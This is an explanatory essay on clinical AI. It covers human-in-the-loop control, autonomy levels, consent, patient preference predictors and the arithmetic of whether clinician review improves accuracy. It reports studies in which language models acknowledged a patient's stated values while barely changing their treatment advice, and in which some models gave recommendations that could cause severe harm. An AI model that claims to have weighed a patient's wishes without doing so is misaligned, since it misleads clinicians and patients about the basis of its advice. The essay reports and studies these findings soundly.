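# Human control, consent and privacy in clinical AI

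## What clinical AI does and who acts on its output

Clinical AI is software that uses patient data to predict, diagnose, recommend or carry out a step in medical care. It ranges from programs that mark a shadow on an X-ray to those that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis or draft consultation notes. Most clinical AI is decision support, which informs or advises a clinician who must act before anything happens to the patient. Some is autonomous, meaning its output takes effect without a clinician approving that case. For example, Utah has let an AI system renew prescriptions, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026).

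Doctors had a duty to keep patients' information confidential and to get their consent to treatment long before clinical AI existed, and the software complicates both duties. It also raises the question of how much of a medical decision a person has to make, which hardly came up when only people could read X-rays.

### One patient's X-ray

Mrs Dunn, an invented patient, is 63, used to smoke and has had a cough for six weeks. Her family doctor sends her for a chest X-ray. The hospital's computers now hold the new image, her age, her smoking history and some older films. The X-ray software uses some or all of this data, which raises the question of privacy. Using her data to treat her is direct care, and few patients would object to it. But the company that makes the software may also want her film and eventual diagnosis to train its next version. This is secondary use, which doesn't contribute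 to her care and may happen without her knowledge.

The software returns a score of 0.71 for "suspicious nodule" and draws a box around a spot in the right lung. A second program drafts a report that recommends a CT scan. The question of control is who or what acts on this output. A radiologist may read the film and sign the report, and a doctor then decides whether to offer the scan. The hospital could instead let the software book the scan whenever the score passes a threshold. It could also let the software file low-scoring films as normal without a radiologist looking at them. Filing a film as normal is also a decision about the patient, though it is easy to overlook because nothing visible happens.

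The doctor has the authority to offer the scan, but only Mrs Dunn can consent to it, and she may refuse. If the doctor does offer it, she needs to know what the scan is for, what its risks are, how likely the spot is to be harmless and what would happen if she waited. It is much less settled whether the doctor must also tell her that software found the spot, and whether she could have asked for a reading without the software.

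### How a model produces a score or a text

To build the X-ray model, developers collect many old films and label each one, for example as "cancer" or "no cancer". The model guesses the label for each film, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the gap between guess and label. Nobody writes a rule for what a tumour looks like. The developers then measure how often the model's guesses match the labels on films they kept out of training. Given a new film, the model produces a number for each possible label, and the software typically reports the label with the highest number.

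Such a model can do well in testing and still be wrong about a particular patient. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) explains several reasons for this, using the example of identifying plasma cells in bone marrow samples. Doctors count these cells to diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and the usual criteria require abnormal plasma cells to make up at least 10% of the marrow. Experienced specialists disagree about borderline cells, sometimes by enough to change the diagnosis. If the developers settle each disagreement by majority vote, the model is trained without any record of which cells were hard to classify. An accuracy of 94% then means that the model matches its labellers 94% of the time, which is a weaker claim than being right about the disease 94% of the time.

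The score can also mislead. In Gitau's example, a model gives a cell a 52% probability of being a plasma cell and 48% of being something else, and the software reports only "plasma cell". A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the cases it rates at 70% turn out as predicted. Modern image models tend to be overconfident. Even a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong in 30 of every 100 cases it rates at 70%, and the score would not show whether Mrs Dunn's case is one of them.

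Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a program finds something rare. If 5% of the cells in a sample are plasma cells, a program that labels every cell "not plasma" is 95% accurate but finds none of them. When a disease is rare, even a fairly good test can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 1,000 people who have an X-ray have lung cancer, and that a model catches nine of them but wrongly flags a tenth of the other 990. It flags 108 people, of whom nine have cancer.

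Average results can also hide a group of patients for whom the model fails. Gitau gives the example of an unusual form of plasma cell, most common in aggressive disease, that a model might keep missing while its overall figures stay high. The World Health Organization (WHO) raised a related concern in its 2021 guidance, which the UN's telecommunications agency reissued as ITU's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022). A skin cancer model trained on images of one skin colour may be inaccurate on another. Poor data can even teach a model to predict quirks of the data instead of the illness. For instance, if the sickest patients in the training set were all X-rayed on a portable machine, the model may learn to recognise the machine.

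The program that drafted Mrs Dunn's report, by contrast, is a large language model. It learns from a huge body of text to predict the next word from the words before it, and builds its answer one piece at a time. Further training steers it towards answers that people rate highly. It may write "no change since the previous film" because reports often contain that sentence, whether or not anyone compared the films, and the sentence will read just as smoothly if it is false. *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), a review by the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), reports that models that scored 84 to 90% on tests of medical knowledge scored 45 to 69% on clinical decision-making tasks. The review warns that many systems in the published literature are no longer the ones in use, so these figures probably understate what current models can do.

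### WHO's principle of autonomy

WHO's 2021 guidance is addressed mainly to health ministries and has no legal force. It sets out six principles that a group of 20 experts agreed on. The principle most relevant to Mrs Dunn is "protect autonomy". It asks that people keep "full control" over medical decisions and over the systems that deliver care.

How demanding that is depends on how one reads "full". In the same passage of the ITU edition, WHO allows oversight to vary with the risk, as long as it is always meaningful. It suggests that people might decide whether to use AI for a given decision, vary how much discretion the clinician keeps, or have the software rank several options instead of giving one answer. Clinicians should be able to override the system. None of this plainly requires a person to approve every output. A hospital that let software book CT scans and let doctors cancel them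 could argue that it complied, though a critic could cite the same passage to argue that it did not.

The principle also includes confidentiality and valid consent. WHO reasons that people have an interest in making decisions about their own lives, including control over sensitive information about themselves. Consent to care should therefore cover the use of machine learning in diagnosis, prognosis and treatment plans. A patient who withholds consent should not lose essential services, and nobody should offer inducements to those who agree.

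WHO's principle on autonomy covers both the autonomy of humans in relation to machines and the autonomy of a patient in relation to other people. Protecting one usually protects the other, but they can conflict. A doctor who overrules the software and presses Mrs Dunn into a biopsy she does not want keeps a human in control but fails to respect her autonomy. A patient who understands the risks and prefers a quick automated reading to a three-week wait for a radiologist exercises her autonomy by giving up human control. WHO's wording does not establish which should take priority.

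WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2024) applies the same six principles to large multi-modal models. These are related to language models, but they can take in several kinds of data, such as text, images and laboratory results, and produce more than one kind of output. Most of the 500 or more AI models that US regulators had approved for clinical medicine by then did one or two narrow tasks. A general model can attempt many tasks, including some that nobody trained or tested it for, and its authoritative tone leads many users to accept its answers. WHO's list of risks therefore includes automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong) and the loss of clinicians' own skills. For patients who consult a chatbot on their own, the list also includes manipulation, loss of privacy and care outside the health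 system.

The other main addition is a division of duties along the supply chain. One company may train the general model, a second may turn it into a reporting tool, and Mrs Dunn's hospital may buy that tool. WHO asks the developer to be open about its training data and to assess the effects on data protection. Openness matters because outsiders often cannot tell what data went into a model or whether the developer obtained them lawfully. The hospital should keep the tool out of unsuitable settings and clearly warn of its known errors. Governments should require independent audits after release.

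### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the argument about control uses the image of a loop from data to output to action. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each output before it takes effect, as when a doctor signs the order for Mrs Dunn's scan. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person monitors it and can intervene, as when the software books the scan and a radiographer watching the list can cancel it. With humans out of the loop, the system acts and nobody monitors individual cases as they happen, although someone may audit the results later.

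Writers use these terms inconsistently. *Proposed Policy Positions*, from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), describes "human in the loop" as "widely endorsed but poorly defined". In *From digital servitude to AI residents*, for example, Zhai (2026) proposes an "AI Resident", a software agent that prepares packages of low-risk work for a clinician to review, and calls this human-on-the-loop supervision. Most people would call it human-in-the-loop if nothing in the package takes effect until the clinician has reviewed it.

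AMIA's remedy is to distinguish four loops. In the design loop, clinicians and patients help shape the tool. In the governance loop, an institution decides which tools to deploy and on what evidence. In the clinical loop, someone at the point of care accepts, changes or overrides the output. In the learning loop, people monitor the tool's performance and manage updates. On this account, a hospital could take its doctors out of the clinical loop for some X-rays and still have a committee that chose the threshold and checks the error rate every month. Distinguishing the loops makes clear who has been removed, though not whether the committee makes up for the doctor's absence.

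### A five-level scale

The loop terms describe a person's role but give little information about what the software can do. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose a scale from A0 to A4 that combines the two. The table applies it to Mrs Dunn.

| Level | Who authorises the action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | The clinician, who interprets the information unaided | The software shows her old films beside the new one |
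| A1, advisory decision support | The clinician, who decides and places the order | The software gives a score and advises a CT scan |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | The clinician, who approves this order for this patient | The software fills in the CT order and holds it until the doctor releases it |
| A3, bounded delegated action | The hospital, in advance and within fixed limits | The software books the scan whenever the score passes a threshold |
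| A4, adaptive autonomous management | The hospital, in advance, for care that the software adjusts over time | The software runs two years of follow-up and changes the timing of scans as results arrive |

Liu and Liu stress two boundaries. They call the one between A1 and A2 the action-enablement boundary, because from A2 upwards the software prepares something that is ready to execute. The human role looks much the same on both sides, but a doctor who receives a finished order only has to click and doesn't have to think about what to put in it. That is presumably why they ask for approval at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case.

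The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. At A3 and above, the software acts without anyone authorising that particular case at the time. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the technology, draws the same line. It treats drafting a set of orders for a clinician to approve as a different degree of agency from placing them. Actions taken without case-by-case approval can be routine. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026) gives the examples of posting a message in a patient's online portal and updating a medication list.

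A level applies to a task and an action within a particular workflow, so one product can have several levels. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that acts alone on some patients' cases and only supports the clinician on the rest. A higher level does not always mean greater danger, since an A1 score can sway a decision towards chemotherapy, while an A3 system might only follow up a missing blood test. Authority to act determines the level, which seems to be why Liu and Liu record influence over the decision separately.

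The scale is a proposal, and Liu and Liu call for independent studies of whether different assessors would assign the same level to the same system. Other scales define their levels differently. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) has four levels, and its level 2 is semi-autonomous AI. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* has six, and its level 2 is advice that a clinician must approve. Calling a product "level 2" therefore means little unless the scale is named.

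### Use in 2026

Clinicians in 2026 use AI for documentation, imaging, triage and some parts of clinical decision-making, according to DiMe. Tools that listen to a consultation and draft the note cut documentation time by 31 to 47% in pilot projects, though someone has to check the draft for errors. Across 26 hospitals in Britain's National Health Service, AI-supported reading of stroke scans doubled the rate of thrombectomy, a procedure to remove the clot. But about 60% of pilots never reach sustained deployment, and only 15 to 25% of clinical departments move from evaluation to routine use. These figures leave out much of clinicians' AI use, because many also use consumer chatbots to do paperwork and look things up, often without their institution's oversight.

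Most of this activity is at the lower end of every scale. PHTI found in February 2026 that most products on sale were assistive or semi-autonomous, and *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* describes even the newer agents, which carry out several steps in a row, as still substantially under human supervision. Sources differ on whether this should change. PHTI argues that the full value of clinical AI depends on moving to supervised and then full autonomy. Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional and think A1 or A2 may remain the right level for some tasks.

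## Values: whether choosing a treatment needs a human judge

One common argument for human control over medical decisions starts from the fact that every treatment gives up something the patient might want. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Choosing a treatment means trading off goods such as length of life, physical function and safety from immediate harm.
2. The right trade-off depends on the patient's values.
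3. A model ranks treatments by a target that its makers chose.
4. Therefore a person must settle the choice.

The premises are mostly true, but the conclusion does not follow from them as they stand.

### Two patients with the same prognosis

Suppose Mrs Dunn's scan and a biopsy show lung cancer that a surgeon could remove. Mr Hale, another invented patient, is the same age and has the same cancer at the same stage. Surgery gives both of them a better chance of living for years, but some patients die from the operation. Radiotherapy avoids that risk but cures fewer people. The figures below are made up and are the same for both patients.

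| Treatment | Alive at six months | Alive at five years |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 88% | 45% |
| Radiotherapy | 98% | 30% |

Mrs Dunn's husband is dying, and above all she wants to be with him for his last months. Mr Hale wants to see his 13-year-old daughter grow up. Let *w* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a patient gives to being alive at six months, and 1 − *w* the weight given to being alive at five years. Surgery then scores 0.88*w* + 0.45(1 − *w*), and radiotherapy scores 0.98*w* + 0.30(1 − *w*). Radiotherapy scores higher when *w* is above 0.6, so Mrs Dunn should choose it if her *w* is 0.8 (0.84 against 0.79), and Mr Hale should choose surgery if his is 0.2 (0.54 against 0.44).

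A program that ranks treatments by five-year survival in effect sets *w* to 0 for everybody. It would recommend the wrong treatment to Mrs Dunn even if its predictions were all correct.

Real patients differ in much the same way. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed people with operable lung cancer and found them very reluctant to risk dying immediately. When the researchers combined those attitudes with survival data, radiotherapy looked like the better plan for several patients, even though surgery may offer better five-year survival. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) asked 37 healthy firefighters and managers about a different trade-off, between survival and normal speech in cancer of the larynx. About a fifth would have accepted the lower survival rate of radiotherapy to keep their voices.

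### McDougall's argument about ranked treatments

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, criticised Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments. Oncologists at a New York cancer centre had trained the system, which searched hundreds of journals and textbooks. It used statistics on disease-free survival to sort the options into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). McDougall objected that disease-free survival was the goal for every patient, and that this goal was hidden, so doctors and patients might think the computer had simply worked out the right answer.

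McDougall thinks the ranking should be based on the patient's values from the start, and that it is too late for the doctor to bring them in when the two discuss the list. Otherwise, Mrs Dunn would first see surgery in green at the top of the screen and would have to argue for radiotherapy, which is lower on the list.

McDougall's remedy is "value-flexible" software, which would rank the options by the individual patient's values. In the example, the doctor would ask Mrs Dunn what matters to her and enter 0.8 for *w*. A fixed target is therefore a fault of particular products that better design could remove. McDougall does not conclude that a human must choose, which would require the further premise that only a person can find out what a patient cares about and apply it to the choice.

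Di Nucci, in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, rejects that premise. He replies to McDougall that machine learning can take in many facts about a patient and is better placed to reflect individual values than "overworked oncologists". He adds that Watson only gave advice, leaving the decision to the doctor and patient, and that doctors put pressure on patients too. These points are fair, but a colour-coded list can still influence what the doctor and patient decide.

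Di Nucci also argues that if software includes a patient's values in its calculation, as McDougall proposes, its advice is no longer purely medical and becomes harder to inspect. One way to avoid this is to have the software estimate survival under each treatment and let the patient decide how much each outcome matters, as in the table above.

### Diagnosis and treatment

The argument from values is much weaker for diagnosis than for choosing a treatment. In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) use three questions from the medical ethicist Edmund Pellegrino: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. They accept that AI helps with the first two, but argue that the third requires practical wisdom about the patient's values and circumstances.

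What Mrs Dunn wants does not affect whether the spot in her lung is cancer. Specialists may disagree about borderline cells, but they are disagreeing about her tissue, not about what she wants. If software reads films more accurately than radiologists do, her values give no reason to prefer the radiologist.

Deciding what to do after the reading involves values. A hospital that books a CT scan for every score above 0.5 will find more cancers than one that uses a threshold of 0.8, but it will also send more healthy people for scans and biopsies. No measurement can establish how many needless biopsies are acceptable to find one early cancer. A single threshold also applies the same tradeoff to every patient, including those who would rather live with some uncertainty than have a needle biopsy of the lung.

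### The doctor's values and the patient's

If the right treatment depends on Mrs Dunn's values, a doctor who chooses by his own values makes the same mistake as the software. This argument supports her authority to accept or refuse a treatment, but the doctor's authority to decide what to offer needs other grounds, such as his expertise or his accountability for the result.

Doctors' values vary a good deal. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 25 US physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. One was whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharge them. In 24 of the dilemmas, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. The paper also cites earlier work in which doctors' beliefs about proper treatment predicted regional differences in US health spending better than patients'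 preferences did.

The researchers gave the same dilemmas to 12 language models, ten times each. They had labelled every option by whether it promoted or violated autonomy, the patient's benefit, avoidance of harm, and justice. They then calculated which weights on those four values best explained each respondent's choices. The physicians as a group gave autonomy 43.7% of the total weight. Eight models were no further from the group's profile than most individual physicians were, but the other four gave autonomy only 6.1 to 12.8%. Every case stated what the patient or the family wanted, so those wishes had relatively little influence on the four models' advice.

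Each model was also far more consistent than the physicians were as a group. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in about four in five cases, even where the physicians were split. A hospital that relies on one model therefore gives every patient the same outlook, without the choice patients have when they can ask another doctor. Chandak and colleagues regard this reliance on a single model as the main danger, since the 12 models differed from one another about as much as the physicians did.

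The individual percentages are less reliable. When other physicians relabelled the cases, the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only two of the 12 models, although three of the four outliers were still the furthest from the physicians. Newer versions have since replaced several of the models.

### Whether software can respond to what a patient wants

Telling a model about a patient's values does not guarantee that its advice will reflect them. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) added patient preferences to two cases, such as valuing quality of life over length of life. Four models each recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5. They acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points out of a possible four. In the least responsive model, more than a third of the ratings that should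 have moved in a particular direction did not move that way.

The models also differed when no preference was stated. GPT-5.2's recommendations averaged 3.5 for aggressiveness, while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. Telling GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before answering did not make it more responsive. Making it score each treatment against those values seemed to help a little, but the gain could have been due to chance.

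Basu presents this as a pilot, and the models were rating their own advice. The experiment also has no standard for how much the advice should have changed. If one treatment is better in almost every respect, a good adviser would hardly change the recommendation because of a general remark about quality of life. The mismatch is still a problem, because a doctor who reads that the software "considered" a preference may assume that the preference affected the advice.

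University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes one proposed remedy, a plan by Isaac Kohane and colleagues to label clinical AI with the values built into it, such as a preference for saving costs or for aggressive treatment. One label per product may be too crude, since GPT-5.2 scored 4 in Basu's heart case and 3 in the cancer case. A label could warn Mrs Dunn's doctor that the ranking leaves out the next six months, but the doctor would still have to correct for that omission.

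Human clinicians also have trouble taking patients' values into account. McDougall cites research in which few clinicians consistently tried to involve patients in decisions, and fewer still adjusted care to patients' preferences. Even a doctor who asks may get an answer that depends on how the question is worded. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) found that people found surgery much more appealing relative to radiotherapy when they were told the chances of living rather than the chances of dying. Software could ask every patient both ways and flag those whose answers changed, but badly worded questions would bias every patient's answers in the same direction.

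Whether only a person can find out and apply a patient's values is an empirical question. The evidence so far gives little reason to trust language models to do this unsupervised, and only somewhat more reason to trust a hurried doctor. A patient who is awake and competent can correct either.

### Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot speak

Suppose instead that Mrs Dunn is unconscious after a stroke, and her doctors need to know whether to attempt resuscitation if her heart stops. Most people leave no written instructions for such cases. Without them, a surrogate, usually a close relative, tries to choose as she would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment. If nobody knows what she would have wanted, the surrogate chooses what is in her best interests.

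Surrogates are often wrong, and even close relatives are rarely more than 68% accurate, according to *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025). The task also harms some of them. A speaker on the medical podcast GeriPal cited data suggesting that a quarter to a third of surrogates have symptoms of post-traumatic stress afterwards.

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor, an idea that *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces back to 2007. Researchers would survey many people about hypothetical treatments, then use traits such as a patient's age, religion and education to estimate what that patient would want. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first version built with machine learning, using data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. It predicted whether they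 would want resuscitation more accurately than their partners did, but its accuracy on this yes-or-no question was at most 70.6%, so even at its best it was wrong for about three people in ten.

The main objection to such a predictor is that it treats Mrs Dunn as a typical woman of 63 with her background. Respecting her autonomy seems to require a decision based on her own values, even if the statistics happen to give the right answer. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* by proposing to train a language model further on material specific to the patient, such as her emails, medical records and interview answers.

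Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the personalised version is unnecessary if the patient wrote about her wishes and unhelpful if she didn't. If Mrs Dunn once wrote that she would never want to live on a ventilator, her family can read the message without a model to imitate her. Training on the message also discards its date, its recipient and any sign that she was joking. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model relies on patterns from the general population and phrases them in her style, so her family may mistake a guess for her own view. Marchegiani would use AI to search her papers and quote the relevant passages with their dates and sources, and would leave the decision to her next of kin in consultation with the clinicians.

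Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) defend the proposal in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* by comparing it with current practice. They point out that no surrogate offers certainty either, and that some patients have no surrogate at all. They would use the predictor alongside relatives and clinicians, ideally with the patient's advance permission. The predictor could also give reasons that people can check. In their example, it cites a 1990 email in which a man said he would never want to live like a friend's father after a stroke. Marchegiani could answer that the family needs only the email, not the prediction.

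Marchegiani's dilemma is less decisive when the evidence consists of many hints that are too faint to settle the matter alone. Her search tool would give those hints to relatives, whose poor accuracy in judging the patient's wishes was the reason for wanting a predictor. The tool should help if relatives mostly go wrong for lack of evidence, but a predictor might do better if they weigh the evidence badly or confuse their own wishes with the patient's. Researchers can test this only on people who can still answer, because an unconscious patient cannot confirm a prediction.

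Errors may also affect some groups of patients more than others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* notes that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A model trained on medical records could treat the effects of that mistrust as a settled preference about dying.

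In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of the 26 surrogates interviewed supported the use of these predictors, but they wanted surrogates to decide how to use the prediction. Some feared that hospitals would use it to deny expensive care. According to *Patient preference predictors revisited*, no hospital or clinic had adopted a predictor 18 years after the original proposal.

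The predictor is a hard case for the argument from values, which is usually used to show that choosing a treatment needs a human judge. If Mrs Dunn's values should determine her treatment, and software identified them more reliably than her husband did, the argument would favour giving the software's answer more weight than his.

### Dignity and the clinical relationship

One reason to want a person to decide does not depend on accuracy. Illness makes people dependent, and in Pellegrino's account a clinician responds by publicly promising to use medical knowledge for the patient's good. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that software can process signs of pain but cannot make this promise or answer to a suffering person. A patient left to software therefore has nobody to entrust herself to, which they think may violate her dignity. They accept that a clinician who ignores a proven tool without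 good reason fails in a professional duty, but hold that no gain in accuracy would justify replacing the clinician with software.

This argument is most convincing where there is a relationship to lose, as in a conversation about stopping chemotherapy. The radiologist who reads Mrs Dunn's film will probably never meet her, so automating the reading would not deprive her of an encounter. The argument also supports having a clinician present more clearly than it supports letting the clinician choose. A doctor could sit with Mrs Dunn, explain a ranking of treatments that reflects her values and leave the final decision to her.

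Some patients may also prefer not to see a clinician. A man might find it easier to tell a screen how much he drinks, and a woman who lives hours from the nearest specialist might want an automated answer the same evening. In *How Could Artificial Intelligence Change the Doctor–Patient Relationship?*, Montanari Vergallo, Campanozzi and colleagues (2025) seek to protect that relationship, but they concede that some patients may suffer or die needlessly if people keep doing tasks that machines do faster and more accurately.

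It is unclear how many patients feel this way. For *Cautious optimism*, Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025) questioned 20 people in the UK, most of them from minority or marginalised groups. The participants were cautiously optimistic about medical AI, but all had concerns, including alienation and loss of autonomy. They also worried that software would not improve access for everyone, because disability, language, cost or a lack of technical skill could exclude some people.

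The weight given to a patient's preference for software should depend on what dignity protects. If it protects people's control over their own lives, imposing a doctor on a patient who would rather use software violates it. But if dignity is something clinicians owe patients regardless of what patients want, a preference for software does not remove that duty. Defenders of the clinical relationship can also question the preference itself, since a patient who chooses software over a three-week wait might well have chosen a doctor who was free that afternoon.

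## Accuracy: whether a clinician's check improves the decision

The usual reason for having a doctor check software's output is that two checks should catch more mistakes than one. The software may miss a tumour or flag a harmless scar, and a radiologist looking at the same film may notice. They also tend to err in different ways. The radiologist may know that the patient had pneumonia last winter, while the software doesn't get tired at the end of a night shift. The argument requires only that the doctor catch some of the software's errors, not that the doctor be more accurate overall.

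The American Medical Association (AMA) takes a similar view. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said that "physicians have to be in the loop" (Axios, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). But this argument leaves out the risk that doctors can overrule the AI's right answers as well as correct its wrong ones.

### The case for AI alone

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, rejects the safety-net argument. In it, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla claim that generative AI, which includes language models, already rivals or outperforms doctors at getting information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to grow, because AI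 is improving fast while doctors who rely on it may lose their skills. They add that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together, so a doctor whose job is to correct the AI would make care worse.

One explanation for this last claim is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic found this aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts such as doctors. Chess may be a precedent, since by 2017 programs playing alone had overtaken even the best teams of a person and a program.

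According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), the essay makes an exception for radiology, where it still favours doctors and AI working together because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. It also leaves surgery and other physical work to people for now. Mrs Dunn's film would therefore still go to a radiologist, but software might choose her next test and recommend her treatment.

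Two of the four authors stand to gain if they are right. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and his father Vinod has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. In a follow-up essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod disclosed his stake in his son's company, where doctors supervise AI assistants. The essay accepts that such supervision may be a good way to deliver care, but calls for experiments that put AI in control. When people complained about these interests, the oncologist Vinay Prasad replied that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend.

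Even so, the interests are a reason to check which studies the authors counted. They dismissed a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 83 studies and found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But as epocrates points out, newer models have also replaced many of those tested in the authors' own evidence. This double standard is partly defensible because, if models keep improving, an old model's win over doctors still counts, while its loss may be out of date. But a win is weak evidence if the study was badly designed.

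Some critics dispute only part of the argument. Robert Wachter, whose book predicts that doctors aided by AI will provide the best care, debated the essay with Emanuel and Baker-Butler. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), they quote him as agreeing that AI will often outperform doctors when it is given "a curated set of facts", and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. He objects that doctors do much more than diagnose and choose treatments, and that a hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door may likewise discover too late what else he did. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. Whyte replies to the essay that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine. That may be true, but it does not show that a doctor's check makes the test more accurate.

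### When a check helps

Simple arithmetic shows what a check has to achieve. Let *a* be the probability that the software is right. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *f* of its right answers, by changing them to wrong ones. The final answer is right if the software was right and the reviewer left it alone, or if the software was wrong and the reviewer corrected it:

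joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Review improves accuracy only if this is greater than *a*. Subtracting *a* from both sides leaves (1 − *a*)*c* > *af*, so the reviewer must correct more answers than he spoils. Rearranged, the condition is:

*c*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

A radiologist who corrects some of the software's errors can still lower accuracy if she overrules too many of its right answers. Suppose the software is right for 950 of every 1,000 patients, and she corrects 40% of the 50 errors, which is 20 patients. If she also changes 3% of the right answers to wrong ones, she adds 28.5 errors, and accuracy falls from 95% to 94.15%. If she changes only 1%, she adds 9.5 errors, and accuracy rises to 96.05%.

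As the software gets more accurate, a reviewer can change fewer of its right answers to wrong ones before her check stops improving accuracy. The table shows this limit for a reviewer who corrects 40% of the software's errors, however accurate it is.

| Software's accuracy | Corrections needed per spoiled answer, as a ratio of rates (*c*/*f*) | Most right answers she may spoil |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 17% |
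| 90% | 9 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.4% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 0.04% |

Emanuel described the case in the last row, AI that is right 99.9% of the time, in an interview with Ron Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026). He argues that the better the AI, the more likely a doctor's correction is to be a mistake. That follows if *c* and *f* stay the same, but a doctor who knows that the software is nearly always right will probably overrule it less often, which lowers both. The errors that remain may be too subtle for any doctor to catch, or so obvious that anyone could correct them, such as a report that says "no change since the previous film" about a patient with no earlier X-ray.

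A radiologist who is right 85% of the time when working alone can still improve software that is right 95% of the time, provided that she corrects more of its errors than she introduces. So even if AI alone is more accurate than doctors alone, that does not prove it is more accurate than the two together. That depends on how well doctors judge when to overrule it, which only experiments can establish.

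### Errors of unequal harm

The formula treats every error as equally bad, although a missed cancer is usually much worse than an unnecessary scan. Suppose the radiologist who changes 3% of right answers to wrong ones makes 20 corrections, all of them cancers the software missed, and her 28.5 new errors all send healthy people for CT scans. Her review lowers accuracy, but it finds 20 cancers and causes about 28 unnecessary scans. It is worth having if a missed cancer is at least 1.4 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, and few patients would dispute that a missed cancer is that bad.

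The reverse can happen with the radiologist who spoils only 1%. Suppose her 20 corrections spare healthy people a scan, and the 9.5 spoiled answers are cancers that the software found and she dismissed. Accuracy rises to 96.05%, but patients are worse off if a missed cancer is more than about twice as bad as a needless scan.

To allow for this, let *C* be the average harm that a correction prevents and *S* the average harm that a spoiled answer causes. Review then helps if *c*/*f* > (*a*/(1 − *a*)) × (*S*/*C*). Accuracy figures alone aren't enough to decide whether a check is worthwhile, because how much worse one error is than another depends on values, as does the threshold for booking a scan.

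Scores on medical tests also don't reliably predict harm. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) describes NOHARM, a test of 31 language models on 100 real cases that primary care doctors had referred to specialists. The models made recommendations that could cause severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and a model's safety was only moderately correlated with its results on other AI and medical knowledge tests.

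### Experiments on people and AI together

The essay in JAMA relies heavily on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). The meta-analysis covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, at least 20 of them in medicine. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the researchers expressed each performance difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

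People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

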